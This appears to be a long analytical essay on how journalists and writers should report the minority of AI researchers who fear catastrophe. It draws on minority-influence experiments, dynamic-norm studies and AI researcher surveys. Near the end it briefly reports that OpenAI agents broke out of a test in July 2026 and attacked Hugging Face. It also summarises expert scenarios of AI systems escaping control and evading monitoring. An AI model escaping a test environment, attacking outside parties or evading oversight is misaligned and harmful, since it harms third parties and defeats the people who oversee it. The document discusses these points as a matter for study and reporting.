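Moscovici's two confederates also agreed with each other, while the alarmed AI researchers' estimates differ widely, which can make them look confused. The 2023 statement avoided this problem, but its single sentence has no room for doubts or for evidence that would change a signatory's mind.

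Journalists often cut this openness when they shorten quotations. Suppose a researcher says, "I put the chance at about 10%, my colleagues have good objections, and I'd lower it if we could reliably detect deception in these systems." A report that keeps only the 10% makes her sound more rigid than she is, and leaves out the evidence that she and her critics could look for together.

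## Dissenters from inside and outside the audience's own group

People can respond quite differently to the same argument depending on who makes it. An in-group dissenter disagrees with a group that she and her audience both belong to, while an out-group dissenter comes from a group the audience doesn't belong to. A Republican who tells other Republicans that they should worry about climate change is an in-group dissenter, and a Democrat who tells them the same thing is an out-group dissenter.

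### Double minorities and school grants

In 1982 the psychologists Anne Maass and Russell Clark and a colleague presented conservative men with a minority that held liberal opinions on abortion. The minority was male for some of the men and female for others. Maass and Clark called the women a double minority because they differed from the audience in both sex and opinion. The men thought the women were arguing out of self-interest, and the women influenced them less than the male minority did, as Mugny and Pérez recount in *The social psychology of minority influence* (1991).

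Women have more at stake in abortion law than men do, so this experiment can't show whether the men were resisting a different group or a suspected motive. Robin Martin's experiments in British schools avoided this problem because both groups had the same stake. He asked 14- and 15-year-olds how large a grant pupils should get if they stayed at school after 16. A few weeks later they read a text that proposed nearly twice the amount they had named and was supposedly supported by less than 10% of the population.

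Pupils who expected to discuss their answers moved further towards a text's position if it came from their own school than if it came from another school with a bad reputation. Martin found a similar advantage when the text came from pupils of the same sex, and even when he divided the pupils at random into "overestimators" and "underestimators". But when pupils put their answers in a ballot box, the advantage disappeared and even reversed. A messenger from the pupils' own group made it easier for them to agree openly, but there is little sign that it made the argument more convincing.

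In *The effects of ingroup-outgroup membership on minority influence*, Martin (1992) then gave such trivial groups a good or a bad image. The minority from the group with the better image had more influence, whether that was the pupils' own group or the other one. In-group dissenters may therefore have an advantage mostly because people usually think well of their own group.

### The same feminists as insiders and outsiders

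According to the psychologist John Turner's self-categorisation theory, people expect to agree with others like themselves, so disagreement within their own group creates doubt. When an out-group disagrees with them, they can explain it simply by the fact that its members are different.

Barbara David and Turner tested in 1996 how group membership affects a minority's influence. In-group minorities had little influence at first but more later and in private, while participants strongly rejected messages from out-groups, whether these were majorities or minorities. This is weaker evidence for the effect of group membership than it seems. Butera and colleagues explain that the groups were defined by a characteristic related to the message, so participants had reason to reject an out-group's message both because of its source and because it contradicted what they already believed.

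In a second, more useful study from 1999, David and Turner gave feminists a message from an extreme feminist minority. When the setting drew attention to differences among feminists, the extreme group seemed like outsiders and had little influence. When it contrasted feminists with other people, the same group seemed like insiders, and participants moved towards its position after a delay. Whether an audience sees a dissenter as an insider can therefore depend on whom it is comparing her with.

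### The leniency contract

William Crano and Eusebio Alvaro think that groups make an unspoken bargain with their own dissenters, which they call the leniency contract (Alvaro and Crano, 2017, *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny’s Contributions*). Members listen politely and don't argue back very hard, and in return everybody understands that the group won't change its mind. Crano and Alvaro believe that people first accept what they hear and need effort to reject it. If courtesy stops them from making that effort, the argument stays in their minds and can affect related opinions.

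In Alvaro and Crano's 1997 experiment, students read a message against letting gay people serve in the military, which most of them disagreed with. Their opinion on gay people serving didn't change. But when the message came from a minority of fellow students, they became less favourable to gun control, which it hadn't mentioned. Alvaro and Crano had already found that students' opinions on the two issues were linked, although the students didn't see a connection. They argue that a large shift on a related issue can later shift the original opinion too.

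Group members stop being lenient toward a fellow member whose dissent threatens the group's existence. Dissenters from outside the group get no leniency, but Alvaro and Crano suggest they may have an advantage on questions with a checkable answer, because they don't share the group's biases. People can still dismiss them on questions of taste or value.

### Where the theories disagree

In a third account, dissociation theory, Gabriel Mugny and Juan Antonio Pérez argue that an in-group dissenter can be more threatening than an outsider, because people who agree with her may have to see her unattractive traits as their own. People can therefore consider an outsider's argument more calmly.

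| Theory | Who should change more minds in private | When this should fail or reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-categorisation | In-group dissenters | When the audience stops seeing the dissenter as one of its own |
| Leniency contract | In-group dissenters, at first only on related issues | When the dissenter threatens the group, or the question has a checkable answer |
| Dissociation | Out-group dissenters, if siding with an insider would be embarrassing | When siding with the insider costs little |

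The reversals in Martin's experiments fit dissociation theory better than self-categorisation theory. Pérez and Mugny's best-known experiment is harder to interpret. They gave 165 Spanish schoolgirls a message in favour of legal abortion, then an unpopular position, from a minority of either women or men. The girls' attitudes to contraception, which the message hadn't mentioned, became more liberal when the minority was female. This result fits the leniency contract. Alvaro and Crano give conflicting accounts of whether the male minority changed opinions on abortion itself.

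Butera and colleagues suggest that embarrassment can reconcile the findings. Feminists risk little embarrassment by agreeing with more extreme feminists, whereas a Spanish schoolgirl in the 1980s risked a good deal by agreeing with women who wanted legal abortion. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results. *No guts, no glory* (2006) reports that whether a minority belonged to the participants' group hardly affected how persuasive it was. There is fairly good evidence that in-group dissenters win more open agreement, but only weak evidence that they change more private opinions.

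A disliked messenger can also drive away people who already agree. In an experiment by Wood and colleagues, people learned that a minority group held an opinion similar to their own. Those who cared about being different from that group moved away from the opinion.

### Criticism from insiders and outsiders

In related research, the psychologist Matthew Hornsey has studied how people react to criticism of their group. They are less defensive if the critic is a member, which psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect.

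In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) ran three experiments to test whether people distrust outside critics because outsiders know less. Australians reacted more defensively to criticism of Australia from foreigners than from other Australians, even when the foreigner had a lot of experience of the country. Their reactions depended more on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive than on the critic's experience. In another study that year, Hornsey and two other colleagues found that insiders lost their advantage if they didn't seem to care about the group.

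The basic effect has held up well. Thürmer and McCrea write in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (2021) that many of the classic studies had too few participants. They ran a larger, preregistered experiment and found the effect again, as they had in their earlier *Beyond motivated reasoning*. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) found it among African American, European American and Latin American students.

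Thürmer and McCrea also asked people who belonged to neither group. These bystanders objected to one group criticising another too, and the effect was even larger among them than among members of the criticised group. People may therefore be enforcing a general rule that only a group's own members should criticise it. Most newspaper readers are bystanders to the argument among AI researchers, so an activist who accuses AI developers of recklessness may irritate them more than a developer who makes the same accusation.

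### Speaking against one's own side

An in-group dissenter often has the second advantage of saying something nobody expected from her. In 1966 Elaine Walster and her colleagues showed students an interview with a convicted criminal. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him, but he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. The students presumably didn't see the criminal as one of their own, so speakers who argue against their own interest can be persuasive without belonging to the audience's group.

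The two advantages usually occur together in politics. In a 2018 survey experiment, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs gave Americans a correction of false claims about whether scientists agree on climate change, and varied its source. The correction was most persuasive when it came from Republicans, whose party is known for doubting climate change.

In a field experiment published in 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale spent a month showing online videos to people in two closely contested congressional districts. The speakers included a former Republican congressman, a retired Air Force general and a climate scientist who is an evangelical Christian. Afterwards, the share of Republicans in those districts who accepted that climate change is real, harmful and caused by people was several percentage points higher than among comparable Republicans who had not been targeted.

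That is a worthwhile effect for a month of advertising. But the comparison group saw no campaign videos, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from who the speakers were and how much from what they said. Democrats reading the same script might have been nearly as persuasive or much less so.

### Three audiences for a warning about AI

To other AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are clearly insiders. A philosopher who writes about extinction is an outsider, and based on Hornsey's findings, she may meet resistance even if she knows the technical work well. Specialists in AI safety are in between, because other researchers may see them as a separate camp at a machine learning conference but as colleagues when politicians who know nothing about the subject propose to regulate the field.

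If the leniency contract applies, researchers may listen to a worried colleague and become more willing to support safety research without changing their own estimate of the risk. The surveys fit this pattern, since far more respondents wanted extra safety research than gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. But they don't confirm it, because people have many ordinary reasons to want safer technology. The theory also predicts that researchers will be less patient with a colleague who wants to halt their work than with one who wants better testing.

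Dissociation theory is also relevant because of the word "doomer". If researchers are embarrassed to be associated with that label, they may find it easier to accept the argument from an economist or a nuclear physicist, whose reputation is separate from theirs.

Politicians usually define their own group by party rather than profession, so most legislators see even an eminent computer scientist as an outsider and a party colleague with no technical knowledge as an insider. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden, both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Each could speak to an audience that would distrust the other. A warning that comes mainly from one party's politicians could make the other party's voters less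 worried, as in the experiment by Wood and colleagues.

Insiders are harder to identify when the audience is the general public. Few people know an AI researcher, but many may share a nationality or religion with one, or also be parents. Mugny and Stamos Papastamou asked people to name identities they shared with a minority that blamed industry for pollution. Those asked for five were more influenced by the minority than those asked for one. But agreeing with a minority can also make people notice identities they share with it. People who already leaned towards the minority's position found an average of 4.3 shared identities, compared with 3.4 for those who did not.

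### Employees who warn about their own work

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers ranging from greater inequality to human extinction. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let people report concerns anonymously, and not to punish those who go public after other channels have failed.

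These people were insiders to other AI researchers but not to most of the public. Their warning still had added credibility with the public, because readers wouldn't expect it from people whose pay depended on AI companies. That credibility disappears if a reader thinks talk of extinction is marketing, because the warning then seems to serve the employer. The letter's demands don't fit this suspicion well, since they would mostly make it easier for staff to embarrass their employers.

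Resigning can make a warning more believable because the person gives something up to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had left OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to handle very capable AI responsibly. He told the New York Times that he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. *No guts, no glory* found that minorities who had been harassed were more persuasive on several measures, in some cases only when their arguments were weak, so readers may give courage too much weight.

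Resigning can also turn an insider into an outsider. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he joined Anthropic. Former colleagues could see him as someone who cared about OpenAI's original purpose or as someone who now worked for a rival. A reporter who mentions his old job should also mention his new one.

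### What a signature count shows

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from AI company staff, had more than 1,100 signatories when it was launched in July 2026, far more than the 13 names of 2024. But like the 2023 statement on extinction, it doesn't show what share of eligible people signed. Those 1,100 signatories would be 22% of the total if 5,000 people were eligible, but only about 2% if 50,000 were.

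The missing total affects how much a warning should change a reader's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a company's researchers would warn the public if its work were very dangerous, and 1% would do so even if it were safe. As with Goldman's experts, a warning from one researcher the reader had picked in advance would multiply the odds of danger by five.

In practice, though, readers hear about the researchers who warn, rather than picking one in advance. In a company with 1,000 researchers, about ten would warn the public even if the work were safe, and about 50 if it were dangerous. Ten warnings would be cause for alarm if the company had only 200 researchers, but not if it had 1,000.

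In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. In this case the total number of staff was known, so a reporter could accurately write that nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed. But some may have signed because their colleagues were signing, or because their shares would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

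Fear can also keep people from signing a warning. Six of the 13 signatories in 2024 were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so others may have agreed but kept quiet. The number of verified signatures is therefore only a minimum for how many people agree, though it can be enough to disprove a claim that nobody inside the companies is worried. To find out what share of staff agree, somebody would have to ask all of them, or a random sample, about the same text and let them answer anonymously.

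## Messages that say expert concern is growing

Writers who report a warning often add that more and more experts share it. For example, Sandle wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) that a new survey suggested unease about the pace of AI development was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". "No longer" describes a change over time, which one survey can't show.

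Psychologists distinguish static norm messages, which state how many people now hold a view or do something, from dynamic norm messages, which state that the number is rising. They have tested whether people respond better to dynamic messages, mostly by trying to get them to eat less meat.

### How a small number can put people off

People who are unsure what to do often copy others, so a hotel can encourage guests to reuse their towels by telling them that most guests do. This is harder with an unusual habit, because "30% of people limit how much meat they eat" also implies that 70% don't. Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2024), in *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, warn that a static message, which gives only the current size of a minority, may make people less likely to join it.

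The evidence for this is mixed. Compared with no message about other people's habits, static minority messages slightly discouraged people in some studies, made no difference in others and encouraged them in at least one.

A dynamic norm message is meant to avoid the problem by drawing attention to the direction of change. For example, "More and more people are limiting how much meat they eat" can be true even when most people still eat as much meat as before.

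### The café experiment

The Stanford University psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton reported the best-known tests in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (2017). In three online experiments, people became more interested in eating less meat after reading that others were starting to do so.

The fourth experiment took place at a campus café. People waiting in line filled in a survey in return for a $5 voucher, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Changing Norms Can Spur Eco-Friendly Behavior*. The survey contained one of three messages. The static message stated that 30% of Americans "make an effort to limit their meat consumption", as quoted on Plant Yourself's podcast page *Three Words That Can Double Your Influence with Gregg Sparkman*. The dynamic message stated that 30% had started to make this effort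 in the past five years. The control message was about social media.

Stanford News (2017) reported that 34% of those who read the dynamic message ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of those who read the static one and 21% of the control group.

The dynamic message therefore doubled meatless orders only in comparison with the static message. Compared with the control group, it raised them by about 60%. If about 100 people read each message, sampling error alone means the true gap between the dynamic and static messages could be anywhere from 5 to 29 percentage points. The two messages also stated slightly different facts. If 30% of Americans had started to limit meat in five years, and others had been doing so for longer, the total would be above 30%, so some customers may have responded to the larger total as well as to the increase.

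In a fifth experiment, during a drought, Sparkman and Walton tested a habit that was already common. Residents who learned it was becoming more common did fewer loads of laundry over three weeks.

In *Trending Norms* (2019), the psychologist Chad Mortensen and his colleagues similarly found that people conformed more when they learned that a minority was growing than when they learned only its size.

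### Replications and failures

Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Developing a Scalable Dynamic Norm Menu-Based Intervention to Reduce Meat Consumption* (Sparkman, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) tested dynamic messages on real menus in four field experiments. In the first three, vegetarian orders rose by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, though not always by enough to rule out chance. In the fourth, at a fine-dining Italian restaurant, vegetarian orders fell by 3.7 points.

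Aldoh and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests, with 1,294 British participants. Other scientists reviewed the plan before the results were known. Their summary, PCI Registered Reports' *No short-term benefit of a dynamic norm intervention*, notes doubts about the rigour of some earlier studies. Some participants read that 33% of British people had taken steps to eat less meat and that the figure had risen every year for five years. Others read a static message, with no trend. The message about the rise did no better than the static one at changing attitudes, interest or intentions, either immediately or a week later. Adding a picture of the trend helped at first, but there was no sign of a further benefit after a week.

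One possible reason is that participants already knew about the trend, so the message added little. In earlier research by the same team, more than 80% of participants expected people in Britain to eat less meat in future.

*Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, an article in Regression to the Meat, a newsletter about research on eating less meat, reviews other attempts. Most found no clear effect, and a few found that people bought fewer vegetarian meals. In one set of online experiments, the message convinced people that meatless diets were becoming more popular but did not make them want one. In a study of workplace cafeterias, researchers interviewed 155 customers after eight weeks of banners, posters and floor stickers, and only three could correctly recall the message about the trend.

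Dynamic messages can backfire on other subjects too. *Impacts of ecosystem service message framing and dynamic social norms* reports a test of advertisements for restoring tropical forests, in which people were less willing to give money or help when the advertisement mentioned growing support. That advertisement also asked "Will you join them?", which some readers may have found pushy.

*Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026), a meta-analysis of 79 studies on environmental behaviour, provides the broadest evidence. It found average correlations of .03 to .10. Effects of that size would raise the share of people choosing a meatless meal from 50% to between 53% and 60%. The gap between the two messages in the café was about .20 on the same scale, so it was probably unusually large.

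Even these small averages may be too high if researchers publish successes more readily than failures. In a separate meta-analysis of 89 studies on all kinds of norm messages about health, the average effect disappeared once the analysts corrected for this bias.

### Why a rising number might persuade

Sparkman and Walton proposed two main explanations. One is preconformity, acting now in line with what one expects to become normal. A diner who thinks most people will eat little meat in ten years may cut back now. In two of the online experiments, people who read the dynamic message expected others to eat less meat in future, and this expectation partly explained their greater interest in eating less themselves. Mortensen's team also found that people expected the trend to continue.

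The other explanation is that people infer why others are changing. Giving up a habit takes effort, so a diner who hears that many people are giving one up may conclude that the change matters to them and that it is possible. The Association for Psychological Science gives the example of a smoker, who may think non-smokers are a different sort of person but can recognise herself in smokers who are quitting.

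A third possibility is that a dynamic message persuades people by giving them a false idea of how many others already agree. In seven experiments, marketing researchers found that people tend to mistake a growing number for a large one, even when the true share is only about 15%.

### From lunch to experts' beliefs

Nearly all this research concerns what ordinary people do, such as ordering lunch or washing clothes. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers become more worried about a danger when they learn that a growing share of experts is worried. One experiment that Aldoh and colleagues describe came a little closer, because it concerned a profession. Female students became more interested in careers in science and engineering after learning that more women were choosing them. But unlike readers of AI news, those students were considering whether to join the group they learned about.

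The experiments that most resemble reading a newspaper had mixed results. In 2021 Sparkman and others gave Americans opinion articles about the growing number of people eating less meat. Participants whose articles encouraged cutting back reported eating 7% to 9% less meat for at least five months. The articles also described benefits for health and the climate, so reading about the trend may not have caused the change. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a nationally representative sample, they found no effect.

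Preconformity makes less sense for beliefs than for habits. Someone who adopts a habit early may avoid being left behind, but a prediction that more researchers will fear AI next year is a poor reason to fear it now. If current evidence justified more fear, well-informed researchers should already feel it.

If many researchers studied new evidence and became more worried, a reader has grounds to suspect that the evidence is important. But a rise in the share of worried researchers supports this inference only if researchers changed their minds. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are alarmed, and 500 newcomers join, of whom 300 are alarmed. The alarmed share rises from 40% to 47% although nobody has changed their mind.

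Two other findings suggest that the message would be weak for AI. Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues found that dynamic messages worked better when they referred to people in general than to a specific group. In a Dutch study, reading that 80% of the population was cutting down on meat influenced people more than reading that 20% was. "A growing minority of AI researchers" describes a specific group and a view that most of its members may not hold.

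### Has concern among AI researchers grown?

Katja Grace's four surveys are the best evidence on how expert concern has changed, because AI Impacts has kept almost all the questions the same. The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues with those Portfolio reports for the December 2024 survey. A dash means neither source gives a figure. The row that combines three versions of the extinction question uses an average calculated from the 2023 results.

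| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% | – |
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment, basic version | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Gave extinction or disempowerment at least 10%, three versions combined | – | – | about 46.5% | 51% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

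Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points. With 559 respondents in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, a fall of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2023 survey added four venues to the original two, which could have changed the result, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new and old venues held similar opinions. The average probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad together, also fell slightly, so the fall doesn't simply mean that researchers became more hopeful.

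Fewer researchers met this test of alarm in the year after ChatGPT's release than before it, though many news outlets were reporting that AI experts were increasingly alarmed. But researchers did become much more impressed by AI's progress. The date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

By December 2024 the date had moved to 2042, and this time concern about extinction had risen too. On the basic question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and 47% of respondents to that version had already given at least 10% in 2023, so the median could double when only three or four more people in every hundred answered 10% or more.

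The share giving at least a 10% chance is a better guide to the size of the change. It rose by about four and a half points across the three versions. With sampling error, the true rise could be anywhere from about one to eight points, so the share probably did rise. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys, and a small change in who chose to answer could produce a rise of this size or hide a larger one.

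The clearest long-term increase is in support for safety research. The share of respondents who said society should give it more priority than it currently does rose from 49% in 2016 to 68%, and has barely moved since 2022. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016, but the rise is too large to be due to chance. The same answer may also mean more in later years. If society already gave safety research more attention in 2023 than in 2016, respondents who still wanted more were asking for a higher level of effort.

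Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good long-term outcome fell from 20% to 10%. A writer could accurately call this a decline in optimism, but it isn't evidence of growing fear of catastrophe, because the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed the same.

Concern about several nearer dangers did not grow between 2023 and 2024. The share who rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern went from 86% to 83%. For manipulation of public opinion, it went from 79% to 77%.

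### How to find a trend by choosing the numbers

A writer can make concern seem to rise by choosing a convenient starting year. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey, which a different team ran, and more than double that in 2023. But the 2023 median was the same as the one in 2016.

Which answer a message cites can matter as much as which year. On Grace's question about the best pace of AI progress, the share choosing "much slower" nearly doubled, from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. But the total share who wanted progress to be either much or somewhat slower went from 35% to 34%, so the group that wanted to slow down had become more emphatic without growing.

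Comparing different surveys can also create a false trend. Playtech reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll wanted to slow down the most advanced AI. That is higher than the 34% from December 2024, but Cybernews asked a different question of a different group, and its figure has a margin of error of more than nine points in either direction.

Writers may also mistake stronger warnings for warnings from more experts. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as saying that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His change of mind about timing is news, but he had worked on this danger for years, so he was not a new member of the alarmed minority.

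### Following the same people

Even an accurate comparison between Grace's surveys can't show that individual researchers changed their minds, because she invited a different list of people each time. A panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions repeatedly, could separate changes of mind from changes in who was surveyed.

The experts who estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people belong to such a panel. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives only one set of their answers, so there is no earlier round to compare them with.

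A hurried reader could still mistake some of those results for growing concern. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The figures rise because a longer period gives a catastrophe more time to happen. They all come from the same survey, so they can't show that the experts are becoming more worried.

The panel's answers do suggest one good reason concern could grow. If an expert thinks catastrophe is more likely when progress is rapid, and then sees AI improving quickly, she should raise her overall estimate of the risk, even if she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous rapid or slow progress would be.

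### Sentences the surveys allow

| Sentence | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| "More AI researchers want greater priority for safety research than in 2016." | Yes. The share rose from 49% to 72% by 2024, but most of the rise came before 2023. |
| "The share of surveyed researchers who gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024." | Yes, though the rise is small and different people answered. |
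| "Researchers' estimate of the extinction risk doubled in a year." | Misleading. The median on one version doubled, but the mean rose by about two points. |
| "Since ChatGPT appeared, more and more AI researchers have feared catastrophe." | No. On the question about extreme outcomes, the alarmed share fell from 48% to 38% in the first year. |
| "AI researchers increasingly want to slow down." | No. The total was 35% in 2023 and 34% in 2024. |
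| "AI researchers are changing their minds about the danger." | Unknown, because nobody has published answers from the same researchers over time. |
| "Expert concern is growing." | Too vague. It doesn't name a group, a test of concern or a period. |

The present tense in "is growing" is also a problem. Grace published the latest results in September 2026, but her respondents answered in December 2024. Since then, AI systems have become much more capable, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. A writer could reasonably guess that more researchers are alarmed now, but should say that this is a guess.

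A writer can check for bias by asking what she would have written a year earlier. If a rise of four or five points in 2024 justifies the headline "Experts' fear of AI is growing", then the ten-point fall in 2023 justified "Experts' fear of AI is shrinking", which few people who like the first headline would have been happy to print.

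## Statements that report both the minority and the majority

Scientific panels, medical committees and courts often have to publish one document on behalf of members who disagree. Some record the disagreement in ways that could help anyone writing about the minority of AI experts who fear catastrophe.

### How the International AI Safety Report words disagreement

The British government commissioned a series of scientific reports on advanced AI after an AI safety summit in 2023 and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on the likelihood of such scenarios "varies greatly": some experts consider them implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention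 because the harm could be so severe.

Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about how capable future systems will be, whether those systems will tend to act against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. Sceptics argue that AI will never have the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues add that current systems can't cause a loss of control, although experiments have found early signs of some of these abilities.

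A reader learns from this what might change an expert's mind, which a percentage can't show. A researcher who doubts that AI will ever carry out long plans may start to worry if it does. Another who relies on monitoring may worry only when a system evades it. In a survey, both might put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. But the reader doesn't learn how many people hold each view.

More than 100 experts contributed to the report, but the headline "100 experts warn" would be wrong, because the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any one contributor. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, but also Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take Katja Grace's survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a reply to the 2023 statement on extinction.

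Under the procedures for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decided if the advisory panel couldn't agree, but members who still disagreed could also have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Readers could then see which sentence somebody objected to. But governments nominated nearly all the panel, so such notes can't show how common an objection is among researchers.

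The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council add such footnotes to a United Nations report on AI, partly to give the report political legitimacy. A reader might then mistake a political objection for a scientific one unless each footnote named its author.

### Votes, minority opinions and dissents

In December 2020 a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. Several members had questioned only whether there was enough evidence on 16- and 17-year-olds, but a reader who saw just the count might conclude that four experts thought the vaccine unsafe. Readers need the exact question and the objectors' reasons as well as the count.

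Doctors who disagree with a medical panel's advice sometimes publish their own reasons. Around the start of 2014, an American panel on high blood pressure relaxed its advice for people aged 60 and over, telling doctors to aim for an upper reading below 150 instead of 140. Five of the 17 members disagreed and wrote a separate article, subtitled *The Minority View*. They argued that the evidence was too weak to justify the change and that it might lead to more strokes and heart disease. Doctors could learn from the article how many specialists disagreed, who they were and what worried them. They would have learned none of this from a statement of the consensus alone, and the figure "29% of the panel disagreed" would have left out the names and the reasons.

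Judges in many courts publish dissents too. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that Lilly Ledbetter had complained too late about being paid less than men, because the deadline ran from her employer's original pay decisions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the minority that each smaller pay cheque was a new act of discrimination, and that workers often don't know what their colleagues earn. She invited Congress to change the law, which it did in 2009. The vote count alone would not have shown what needed changing. The European Union's Court of Justice publishes neither votes nor dissents. This helps to shield its judges from pressure from their home countries, but readers can't tell a unanimous ruling from a narrow one.

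Unlike judges, who hear the same case and argue about it before a binding majority vote, AI researchers answer a survey alone, and their majority can't settle the question.

Survey teams could still follow the courts' example by printing respondents' objections beside the results, as Michael's team did in 2022. Scientific American quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, who took part in Grace's 2023 survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Readers who see only the percentages won't learn of his objection, even though his answer is included in them.

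### Building a model statement

A good statement gives the share of experts who hold each view, which the International AI Safety Report leaves out, and their reasons, which Grace's surveys leave out. The table starts with the sentence "AI researchers fear human extinction" and uses Grace's December 2024 survey to make it more exact.

| What to add | Wording | What readers may get wrong without it |
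|---|---|---|
| Population | Researchers who had published at six leading AI venues | They may picture company bosses, or everyone who works with AI |
| Date | December 2024 | They may take the answers for current opinion |
| Question | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | They may think the question was only about everyone dying |
| Threshold | At least a 10% chance | They may think that these researchers expect a catastrophe |
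| Share | 51% | They may imagine a handful of researchers, or nearly all |
| The rest | 49% gave less than 10% | They may forget the others, or assume that the others see no danger |
| Response rate | About 10% of those invited | They may treat the respondents as the whole field |
| Reasons | Why some experts worry and others don't | They may blame ignorance or bias |

51% is too close to half to call a majority safely, so "about half" is better wording. Adding a second threshold also helps, because the 26% who gave at least a 25% chance are clearly a minority and think the danger is much greater than one in ten.

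The reasons for the disagreement have to come from sources other than Grace's survey. Bengio and colleagues give some for each side. Field found that his 111 respondents formed two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A writer can use these sources to explain the disagreement, but shouldn't imply that Grace's respondents gave the same reasons.

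**In 25 words:**

> About half of AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the rest gave it a lower chance.

This version keeps the event, the threshold, and both the minority and the majority. Its most serious omission is the response rate. If only 30% of the people who didn't respond would have given the event at least a 10% chance, the true share would be about 32%, and readers of this version would have no reason to suspect it.

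**In 60 words:**

> In December 2024, researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. About half said at least 10%, including about a quarter who said at least 25%, and nearly half said less than 10%. Only about 10% of those invited responded, so the true shares could differ.

Readers now know whom the survey reached and how few of them replied, but not why the researchers disagree or whether the worried half ranks extinction above other dangers.

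**In 150 words:**

> In December 2024, Katja Grace's team surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Of the 1,489 who answered, 51% saw at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. About a quarter said 25% or more, and nearly half said under 10%. Only about 10% of those invited responded, so the true shares could be higher or lower. In another survey, existential risk came up in only about 3% of researchers' answers about what worries them most. Experts who take the danger seriously think future systems could pursue goals nobody intended and evade human control, while those who find it implausible think AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both surveys measure only opinions, and nobody can yet check whether researchers' estimates are too high or too low.

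The 3% comes from the London survey, in which Karanam reports that existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns.

Even a 150-word statement leaves out details, such as that the 51% combines three versions of the question. A specialist would want to know this, but the response rate matters more to most readers.

### What people object to in a warning

Researchers have tested several kinds of AI warning on the public, though not a statement like these.

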